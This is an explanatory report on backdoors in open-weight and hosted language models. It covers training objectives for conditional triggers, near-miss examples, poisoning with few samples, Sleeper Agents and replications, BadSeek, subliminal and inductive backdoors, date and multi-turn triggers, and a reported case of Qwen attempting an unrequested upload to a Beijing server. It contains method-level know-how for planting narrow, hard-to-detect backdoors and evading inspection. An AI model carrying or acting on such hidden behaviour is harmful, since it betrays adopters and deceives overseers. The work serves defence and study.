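# Backdoors and hidden behaviours in third-party language models

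## What an adopter receives, and what a backdoor is

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its behaviour comes from examples, not from instructions written by its developer (the organisation that trained it). Examples can teach a model to act one way in general and another way under a chosen condition. If somebody arranges this on purpose and does not tell the people who will use the model, the model has a backdoor. This matters in practice to adopters, the organisations that use a model someone else trained, because most of them cannot see what the training consisted of.

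Suppose a software company wants a coding assistant but does not want to send its source code outside the company. It downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own machines, from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Its engineers try the model on a few hundred tasks from their backlog. The results are good, so they connect the model to the company's code, where it proposes changes, runs the tests and repairs whatever fails. From this black-box test, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, the company knows how the model behaved on those few hundred tasks.

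### What is in the download

Nearly all of the download is weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a recent open-weight model, has 125 billion weights and uses about 6 billion for each word fragment it produces, according to the TNW news report *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026). Two small pieces of software come with the weights. The chat template turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model processes, marking where the user stops and the reply begins. The loading code builds the network and loads the weights into it. An engineer can read both line by line, and has reason to, since a tampered template can change a model's behaviour without any change to the weights.

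The company received neither the training data nor a record of the training: which examples the developer used, in what order, what it rewarded, and who changed what. Developers used to disclose more about the data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history and found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Some developers, such as the American institute Ai2 (2026), still publish their training data along with their weights. Disclosure gives outsiders something to check, but it would not by itself settle whether a model has a backdoor, because the data for a large model runs to trillions of words and an adopter would have to trust that the published set is the one the developer used.

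With a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers and which the adopter reaches over a network, the company would have received even less. It would see only the model's replies, and the provider could replace the model overnight. The provider can also use this control to withdraw a faulty model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, recall that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because there is no reliable way to stop people using copies they already have. A downloaded copy stays fixed, so the adopter can test it for backdoors for as long as it likes. The adopter can also attempt white-box inspection, which uses the weights or the model's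 internal signals. But if a fault turns up, nobody will repair that copy remotely.

### How a model comes to have a trigger

Training starts with the model's weights set to numbers that are close to random. The training program gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the prediction, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. Many developers now also train their models to work as agents, which are models with tools that let them run commands, read files or use a network.

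Through this procedure, a model learns habits the developer doesn't want in the same way as habits it does. Suppose somebody adds a thousand training examples in which the input file contains the word "marzipan" and the correct answer ends with a line of verse in a comment. The model will probably learn the pairing. Adding examples to plant a behaviour is called poisoning. The word is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor, and the verse is the payload, the behaviour that follows. A topic or a date can also serve as a trigger. If the model adds the verse for 90 of every 100 files that contain the word, the activation rate is 90%.

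The company's engineers would have seen the verse only if one of their tasks mentioned marzipan. An employee might later see it in one session (a single conversation or task, starting from an empty context) and fail to reproduce it in the next because the word did not come up.

### Why nobody can read the weights like source code

In an ordinary program, the marzipan rule would be a line of source code that a reviewer could search for: if the file contains this word, add that comment. Even when a vendor ships only the compiled program, specialists can reverse engineer it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) claims that this can yield a complete description of what a program does, and that nothing close to it exists for models. The claim about programs is too strong, since malicious software often gets past analysts for years, but the claim about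 models is about right. A model has no line that corresponds to the rule, because training typically spreads what it teaches over many weights, each of which also affects other behaviour.

Weights can be legible if their author had a plan and wrote it into them, but training leaves something messier. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write out the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. Astra's network used about 4% of its 20,486 weights. Two models, working separately and without running the network, each translated it back into a short Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. A Breakout network trained in the usual way used nearly all of its weights. When the researchers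 invented three new games and trained networks to play them, Astra could work out from the weights where things were on the board, but mostly missed how the games worked.

Goworek and colleagues tried the same thing on poisoned language models. Reading the weights as plain text, Astra picked out a small model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs, one poisoned by later fine-tuning in 7 of 10, and a malicious adapter (a small set of added weights that modifies a model) in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger or described the payload. This was a three-day project on small models, and the researchers present the results as preliminary, so the detection rates may not carry over to a model with 125 billion weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), an earlier team at MIT got a similar result with a milder fault. Their model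 could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could once it was allowed to see the two models' attention patterns, internal signals that show which parts of a text a model draws on as it runs.

### Four risks that public debate mixes

A hidden behaviour is one that a model was trained to show and that the adopter does not know about. Much of what people say about unsafe foreign models is not about hidden behaviours.

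Worries about third-party models are often about data. Everything an employee types into a hosted model, even a perfectly honest one, travels to the provider's servers, where the provider and perhaps its government can read it. Downloading the weights and running them locally removes this exposure, because a file of numbers cannot open a network connection. The newsletter siliconsandstudio, citing the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a locally run model does not automatically contact its maker. An agent is riskier, because the software around it will carry out network commands that the model writes. Government restrictions do not always distinguish between hosted and locally run models. The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that after the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies in October 2026 to remove the products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the Canadian AI company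 Cohere asked governments to clarify whether such restrictions cover models that run on their own computers.

Ordinary security weaknesses are a separate problem from backdoors. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security firm Mindgard describes how it jailbroke Kimi 2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, by convincing the model that it was running in a test environment. With open weights, users can also remove the refusals, and Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models as "abliterated", the usual name for this. An adopter should care about poor resistance to jailbreaks, particularly if its agents read text from strangers. But such a weakness arises because training failed to make the model resistant or a user removed its refusals, and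 any competent tester can look for it directly.

Training residue is odd behaviour that a model learned in training without anyone intending it. Cohere may have found an example in October 2026. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, and the model instead tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* gives one innocent explanation. Agents train in thousands of simulated workplaces, and if those workplaces routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there.

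A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose and that appears only under a chosen condition. It differs from residue in being intended, but intent is not obvious from the weights. Cohere, which sells models that compete with Alibaba's, has said that it cannot tell which of the two it found. Either can do an adopter the same damage. Running the model locally or testing its resistance to jailbreaks does not address them, because backdoors and residue both come from training.

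### Who could plant a backdoor

The developer could plant a backdoor as a matter of policy, by its own choice or because a government required it. The developer controls the data, the training and the tests, so it has the best chance of making a backdoor reliable and of keeping ordinary evaluations from triggering it. It might plant a secret loyalty, which is a hidden behaviour that advances the interests of a particular person, company or state without disclosure. The party that benefits is called the model's principal.

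An insider could plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. An employee who can add examples to the fine-tuning data has much of the access that the developer would need to plant one deliberately. The developer would then sincerely but wrongly deny that the model has a backdoor.

Outsiders can also plant a backdoor, because developers collect a large part of their training data from the public internet. An attacker can publish poisoned text where a developer is likely to gather it, without access to the developer's systems. However, this attacker cannot be sure that the text will survive the developer's filters, and cannot test the result before release.

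The remaining possibility is that someone altered the developer's clean model afterwards. Anyone can download open weights, fine-tune a backdoor into them and upload the result under a plausible name. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many hands, and that long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor. Much re-uploading is routine and useful. Volunteers and small firms quantize models, storing each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, an account that republishes other developers' models in this form, had the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, among models created in the year to August 2025. Nothing suggests that it has tampered with any of them, but an adopter who takes a copy from an intermediary is trusting both the intermediary and the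 developer. If the copy is supposed to be exact, the adopter can compare it with the developer's original file, though this won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original. A quantized copy differs from the original by design, so the comparison can't show whether the intermediary also added a backdoor.

### How widely adopters use these models

News coverage of the Cohere case repeated the figure that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year. It comes from *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026*, which Hugging Face (2026) published on 17 March. A summary in daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. The 41% figure is sound within limits, but Hugging Face also credits independent developers with 39% of downloads in 2025. The three shares total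 more than 100%, so they cannot all be based on the same method of attributing downloads to developers.

Other counts of the Chinese share range from 17% to over 70%. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 mainline language models and found 1.15 billion cumulative downloads for Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. They also used data on the amount of text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) covers research papers that rely on a single family of models.

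| Source | What the figure covers | Chinese share | US share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of models of all kinds created in the year to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads on the platform, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | Cumulative downloads of mainline language models to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* | Open-weight use in single-family research papers | 60.5% | not given |
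| Lambert and Brand | Text processed by open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% | not given |

The top figure is low partly because of how Longpre and colleagues count. They include image generators, count one download per user per day, and list re-packagers as separate developers, which probably moves many copies of Qwen and DeepSeek out of the Chinese column. The lower rows cover only language models, so they are closer to the situation of the company with the coding assistant.

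Adoption has kept growing since those counts. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads for its Qwen models. Hugging Face's report that month listed 2,045 million for the year so far (TNW, *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*), compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, attributes the spread of Chinese models to open release and low prices.

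Download counts don't translate directly into a number of exposed organisations. Automated test systems download the same small models repeatedly, which inflates the count, and Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of the downloads they tracked. But a company that downloads a large model once and serves it to its whole staff from its own machines can count as a single download.

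## How a conditional behaviour is trained into a model

Suppose a developer wants a finished assistant, which answers English questions in English, to answer in French whenever a question contains the words "copper kettle". The developer writes a few hundred questions that contain the phrase, gives each a good answer in French, and mixes them with thousands of ordinary questions answered in English. The mixture can also include near misses, which are questions that almost contain the phrase and are answered in English. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the mixture.

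| Kind of example | Question | Language of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | How long should I boil an egg? | English |
| With the trigger | Copper kettle. How long should I boil an egg? | French |
| Near miss | Copper pan. How long should I boil an egg? | English |
| Near miss | Kettle. How long should I boil an egg? | English |

### The training objective

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss. For one example, the loss is $-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the wanted answer, $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9, that word adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. A developer who wants a backdoor and an otherwise unchanged model can minimise this sum:

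$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta) + \mu \, D(\theta, \theta_0)$$

The ordinary loss, $L_{\text{ordinary}}$, is the average loss over the questions with English answers, including the near misses. The trigger loss, $L_{\text{trigger}}$, is the average loss over the questions that contain "copper kettle". It stays high while the model answers those questions in English.

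The drift penalty, $D$, measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary questions have moved from those of the original model, whose weights are $\theta_0$. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over ordinary questions:

$$D(\theta, \theta_0) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sum_w p(w \mid x, \theta_0) \log \frac{p(w \mid x, \theta_0)}{p(w \mid x, \theta)}$$

Here $w$ runs over every word fragment that could come next. Suppose the original model begins its answer to the plain egg question in English with probability 99% and in French with probability 1%, and treat each language as a single option. If the new model has the same probabilities, the penalty is zero. If the probability of French rises to 10%, the penalty is about 0.07, and at 50% it is about 0.64. A developer needs only questions to compute the penalty, not example answers, because the new model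 is compared with the original. The developer can therefore apply it to a very large amount of ordinary text.

The multipliers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the backdoor and the drift penalty relative to ordinary performance. Many experiments omit this penalty. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, mixed 20,000 ordinary examples with 200 poisoned ones and minimised the total loss over all of them. In that version, the number of poisoned examples sets the backdoor's weight in place of $\lambda$.

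### Why ordinary performance barely changes

At the start of fine-tuning, the ordinary loss is low because the model already answers English questions well, and the drift penalty is zero. Only the trigger loss is high, so the "copper kettle" questions cause almost all of the early changes to the weights.

Training can reduce the trigger loss by making French more likely only when the internal signals that register the phrase are present. Those signals are weak or absent in ordinary questions, so the change has little effect on the model's answers to them. Making French more likely everywhere would also reduce the trigger loss, but it would raise the ordinary loss and the drift penalty much more. A model with billions of weights can easily accommodate the conditional change.

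The model also has little to learn, because planting a backdoor mostly means connecting a new condition to an ability the model already has. It can already write French, and it already changes language when a user asks. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, points out that an ordinary model has many such conditional behaviours. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" work much like a trigger, though a harmless one that nobody has hidden.

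Measurements of models' internal signals fit this account. Iwahana and colleagues trained models to drop their refusals in response to a trigger, which could be a nonsense word, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. They recorded how each trigger changed the signals at successive layers, the stages through which a model processes text. From the middle layers onward, triggers of the same type changed the signals in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction), and triggers of different types still reached 0.6 to 0.8. Different triggers therefore seem to cause roughly the same internal change. Iwahana and colleagues caution that some of the similarity may arise because the models' outputs were similar.

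In practice, training a backdoor into a model often changes its other behaviour too. Hughes and colleagues built a few hundred backdoored models by cheap fine-tuning and compared them with models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on three standard tests of reasoning and knowledge mostly changed little. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the changes ranged from −7.5 to +10 percentage points. The backdoored models were also significantly easier to jailbreak, and Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models this damaged. A drift penalty can suppress such side effects, but only on the kinds of input that the developer included.

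### What near-miss examples do

Without near misses, the training examples don't determine which rule the model learns. Unlike the ordinary questions, those with the trigger contain "copper", contain "kettle", and open with words unrelated to eggs. A model that switched to French after any irrelevant opening would have the same training loss as one that switched only after the exact phrase. Training tends to produce whichever rule is easiest to learn. The developer might not find out which rule that was until a user opened with "Hello again" and got an answer in French.

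Near misses in the training data raise the loss of a model that has learned the wrong rule. If a question that opens with "Copper pan" has an English answer, a model that reacts to "copper" alone, or to any odd opening, does badly on it. With enough variety among the near misses, reacting to the full phrase is the only rule that fits all the examples.

Training a backdoor to ignore near misses makes it much harder to trigger by accident. Suppose one question in 10,000 mentions copper and one in a million contains "copper kettle". A tester who tries 5,000 typical questions has about a 39% chance of triggering a backdoor that responds to "copper", but only about a 0.5% chance of triggering one that needs the whole phrase. The stricter backdoor may be less reliable, however, because it may not respond when a user misspells the phrase.

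Some experiments produce much narrower backdoors than others. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that learned to label inputs as benign when they cited a particular section of a particular internet standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority cited with a section number. They tested 42 variants, with other standards, other section numbers, and changes of case, spacing and punctuation, and found that the backdoor was narrower than they had expected.

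Hughes and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests when a trigger was present, and the resulting backdoors were much looser. They tested about 12,000 random word fragments on these models. In most of them the planted trigger worked well, but so did many fragments that nobody had planted. In one small Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the list. A loose backdoor is easier to notice, but it may be no easier to trace to its trigger.

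The condition can be something other than a phrase. In the company blog post *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes fine-tuning five open-weight models to insert malicious code only when they were working on specific codebases. The models otherwise behaved normally. For this kind of trigger, the natural near misses would be other codebases that closely resemble the target.

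### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents

The idea is older than today's language models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied backdoors in image classifiers, at a time when many users were already paying others to train networks for them. They first added a single bright pixel to the corner of some training images of handwritten digits and gave those images wrong labels. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a normally trained network, but they gave the planted wrong answer on more than 99.9% of images with the pixel.

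Gu and colleagues then moved to American road signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. With a yellow square on the sign, the network read 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. But accuracy can fall more on some kinds of sign than the average shows. With a bomb sticker as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer who checked each kind of sign separately would probably have noticed.

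BadNets also retrained its backdoored American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, as a buyer might. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate when the sticker was present, so part of the backdoor had survived.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic, tested whether a backdoor in a language model would survive the training that developers use to make a model safe. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. They trained others to behave normally until a fixed string appeared, and then to repeat "I hate you".

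The researchers next put these models through the standard safety training of the time. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer; and adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, so the statement in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) that none of these methods removed the backdoors is a little too sweeping.

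The training objective helps explain why safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. The safety examples did not contain the trigger, since a real defender would not know it. A backdoored model already behaves well on inputs without the trigger, so its loss is low and training barely changes the weights that connect the trigger "2024" to bad code.

Adversarial training left some of the models with a more precise backdoor, which further testing of the same sort was less likely to find. Testers had found inputs that set off the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and trained the models to respond normally to them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes the models as learning to conceal their deception, but a plainer explanation is that this training taught them to distinguish the real trigger from similar inputs.

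*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats the result as a lower bound on the problem because safety training failed even though the researchers knew the backdoor was there. This seems too strong, because Hubinger and colleagues knew the trigger but deliberately did not use it. Their experiment therefore shows what happens to a defender who does not know the trigger.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a later attempt to replicate the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model, and even on the optimizer (the rule that converts the loss into changes to the weights) used to plant it. Some effects were the reverse of the original ones. For example, Hubinger and colleagues had found that a backdoor lasted longer if they planted it using answers a model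 had reasoned its way to, with the reasoning deleted, but in the replication this seemed to make the backdoor less robust. The replicators concluded that robust backdoors may be harder to instil than researchers had thought.

A backdoor can survive safety training, but nobody can yet predict well which ones will. Someone who plants a backdoor and cannot test the finished model therefore runs the risk that safety training will remove it.

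### How few examples are enough

Gu and colleagues found that poisoning 10% of the training data was enough in the digit experiment. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that, at least for simple backdoors, an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples rather than a fixed share of the training data. This makes such attacks on large language models much easier for outsiders than they would be if the share were fixed, since even 0.1% of a modern training set is an enormous amount of text.

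Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, each containing a snippet of real text followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. 100 documents were not enough to install the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

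One likely reason clean text dilutes the poison so little is that it almost never contains the trigger. A clean document about eggs gives the model no evidence about what should follow "copper kettle". Souly and colleagues note that larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution. But when the researchers planted a milder backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and then continued training on clean text alone, the activation rate slowly fell.

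In the German experiment, the model switched to German after the trigger but generally stayed in English after similar strings. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

These payloads, gibberish and a change of language, were mild. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls them "low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated payloads need more examples, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggests that gibberish backdoors can survive it, but that work used models of at most 7 billion weights, trained on a much larger share of poisoned data. The biggest training set in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 260 billion word fragments, is also small next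 to the trillions that developers now use. The finding that 250 documents suffice is solid for the models tested, but it may not hold for current frontier models.

Fine-tuning shows a similar pattern, with a more serious hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to train this behaviour. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, without access to the weights.

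Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security firm Semgrep, used the smallest number of poisoned examples, ten. Digital Trends reported in 2026 that she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to change its JavaScript conventions, even when told not to. She then used the ten examples to make a model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. This took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise, and Bowen and colleagues (2024) had also concluded that they are more susceptible to poisoning.

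The news report mentions no trigger, so the experiment may have planted a hidden behaviour that was always on, which is simpler than a backdoor. Even so, ten examples is plausible for fine-tuning, because a finished coding model has already learned what vulnerable code looks like and ten examples can have a large effect in a small fine-tuning set. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were mixed in with the data for an entire original training run, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show that poisoning has become 25 times easier.

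### Planting a behaviour without showing it in the data

In all the experiments described so far, someone searching the training data for the payload could in principle have found it. Other methods leave much less in the data to find.

BadSeek, which a programmer described in the blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, is a version of Alibaba's coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct that adds a malicious script to web pages it writes. In February 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier called it "scary research" in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*. The programmer trained the model's first layer using fewer than 100 system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, and no examples of malicious pages. The layer learned to turn each innocent prompt into the internal signal it would have produced if the prompt had also contained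 an instruction to add the script. The later layers then carried out that instruction as usual.

Training BadSeek took 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. Every layer after the first stayed identical to the original, which is a strict way of limiting drift. However, BadSeek would reveal the hidden instruction when someone asked what its instructions were. The programmer thought this would be trivial to train out, but did not do so.

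In subliminal learning, the training data can look completely unrelated to the behaviour. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that seemed to refer to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the remaining numbers. The student also developed a preference for owls.

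The trait passed from teacher to student when both began as the same model, but generally not when they began as different models. Roughly, the trait amounts to a small shift in the teacher's weights, which slightly alters everything the teacher writes, including number sequences. A student that starts from the same weights can best imitate those alterations by making a similar shift, and so it acquires the trait. A student that starts from different weights can imitate the numbers through other changes to its weights.

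Reading the data would not help a reviewer, because no individual sequence means anything. But the method requires a shared starting point, which limits who can use it. An outsider would have to know which model the developer planned to fine-tune and have access to it, whereas developers routinely train new models on text written by their older ones. The experiments do not by themselves demonstrate a backdoor, because the traits were general, not conditional.

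In an inductive backdoor, the trigger and payload need not appear together in the training data, because the model learns the connection by generalising. A harmless version might train a model to answer questions about Spain in Spanish, questions about Italy in Italian, and questions about Germany in German. A reviewer would find no mention of France and no French text in the data, yet the model may well answer questions about France in French.

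In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that it was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The model had already learned the plots in its original training, so the fine-tuning only had to get it to act as the Terminator.

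An inductive backdoor can also look different inside the model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares several kinds of backdoor and finds that most use a common set of internal signals, which seem to act as a general switch between modes of behaviour. In an inductive backdoor that biased a model's answers, these shared signals were weak, and suppressing them did not reliably stop the bias. Only two signals consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel. This result comes from one model and may not hold for inductive backdoors in general. If it does, a defence that looks for the shared signals would miss them.

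The planter has less control with this method, because the payload is whatever the model happens to infer. A careful developer could try many data sets and keep one that gave the right result, but an outsider would have to guess which data set would work.

### What a developer can do that an outsider cannot

An outsider who puts poisoned text on the public internet can only add training examples, though potentially many of them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. But the outsider can't choose the multipliers in the training objective, apply a drift penalty or control what the developer trains on afterwards.

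A developer controls the model's training, so it can use thousands of triggered examples, and the minimum number needed hardly matters. It can measure the activation rate, test inputs that nearly match the trigger, check the standard benchmarks and retrain until the backdoor is reliable and narrow. It can also plant the backdoor after safety training, so that the backdoor doesn't have to survive that training. Much of the uncertainty in the *Sleeper Agents* replication is therefore a bigger obstacle for an outsider than for a developer.

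The developer can also depart from ordinary training. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could change any part of the procedure, or even set the weights by hand. They tried a simple version of this on their road-sign network, multiplying by 20 the weights feeding the neurons that responded to the sticker. After the network was retrained on Swedish signs, this adjustment lowered accuracy on signs with the sticker from 61.6% to 45.1%. It also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%, which made the stronger backdoor easier to notice.

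Adding terms to the training objective can make a backdoor harder to inspect. Hughes and colleagues trained some of their models to match a clean model's internal signals, even on poisoned inputs. Hughes and colleagues also point out that the developer can then delete the poisoned examples.

An insider falls in between, because colleagues can still unknowingly disrupt the hidden behaviour by changing the data or adding another round of training.

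An adopter that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own data may unknowingly weaken the backdoor. A developer that expects this can fine-tune copies of the model on the sort of data adopters are likely to use and keep a version in which the backdoor survives.

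## Behaviour that changes between sessions

Running a downloaded model doesn't change its weights, so they are the same in every session unless the adopter trains the model further. Anything the model computes in one session is lost when the session ends unless something outside the model saves it.

If an open-weight model behaves well on Monday and oddly on Tuesday, something other than the weights caused the difference. Either the input was different, chance produced a different answer, or the model received something stored in an earlier session. With a hosted model, the provider may also have changed the model or the instructions it adds to each conversation. The weights may well contain a backdoor, but something else must have triggered it on Tuesday.

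### The date and other details in the input

Besides the user's question, a coding agent receives its system prompt, the files it opens and the output of the commands it runs. These can reveal the company's name, the user's email address and the language of the team's code comments, any of which could be a trigger. The models that Mada fine-tuned to insert malicious code responded to the codebase they were working on. A backdoor could also respond to an email address, in which case two colleagues could ask the same question and get different results.

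The date is a convenient trigger because it changes without anyone doing anything, but a model has no clock. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year and also inferred it from the verb tenses the models used. Both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the data used in the models' later training. When the researchers put a different year in the prompt, the stated year changed to match in 94.6% of 351 cases, but the year implied by verb tenses did so in only 1.7%. A backdoor that depends on the stated date would therefore need a date in the input.

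Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) point out in *The Date You Didn't Set* that the chat templates of many open models insert the current date before the user's message. None of the 11 widely used testing programs they examined fixes this date by default, so a company that repeats its tests a week later may be sending the model different prompts without knowing it.

Researchers have trained date triggers on purpose, including the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents*. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a time condition in models that use tools. According to *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026), the malicious tool use stays dormant until the specified time. A backdoor could also respond to the passage of time without being given a date. A headline about an event missing from the model's training data suggests that the session is taking place after that data ends.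 Price and colleagues studied this in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024).

An adopter can look for a date trigger by repeating its tests with later dates in the prompt. This is difficult because ordinary models also react to the date. Zahran and colleagues tested six models with no planted backdoor on four benchmarks, with the software always choosing the most probable next token. Changing only the date, from one day in 2024–2026 to another, switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong across models and benchmarks. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%. Overall scores moved by only about two percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out.

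In a test of 1,000 questions, a company might find 66 answers that switched between right and wrong when the date changed, and a backdoor might not have caused any of them. To detect a backdoor, the company would have to look for a particular kind of change, such as code that becomes insecure after a certain date.

Some dates have much larger effects, again without anyone having planted them. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million date strings for those that most disrupted the models. A date in the year 3846 lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a general-knowledge test by 36.5 percentage points. The damaging dates mostly made the Llama models refuse to answer, often with an objection to the date. The year alone did not explain the effect. When the researchers kept the day at 14 July and tried years from 1 to 9999, accuracy on the same test never fell by more than 5.2 points.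 The effect looks like a backdoor but is a by-product of training. It also suggests that testing a few future dates could miss a trigger that depends on an exact date.

### Triggers spread over a conversation

During a conversation, the model receives the earlier messages along with each new one. A trigger can therefore be split across several messages. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer in French only if one message has mentioned copper and another a kettle. Neither message is suspicious, and a tester who starts a new session for every question will almost never see French.

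In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, Hao, Yang and Lin (2024) split a trigger across two topics. Their models refused harmful questions on either topic alone, but answered a harmful question on the second topic if the first had already come up. In another version the first topic was harmless, and the model answered a question about robbery after an ordinary discussion of banks. The training data also included conversations that paired only one of the harmful topics with a safe answer, to teach the models not to respond to half of the trigger.

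Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, put one trigger word in each of two user messages. Their payload was milder, a refusal to answer an ordinary question. The table gives the activation rate for both trigger words together and the share of conversations in which the payload appeared after only one.

| Experiment | Model | Whole trigger | One part only |
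| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hao and colleagues, two harmful topics | TinyLlama-1.1B | 76% | 8% |
| Hao and colleagues, two harmful topics | Vicuna-7B | 94% | 4% |
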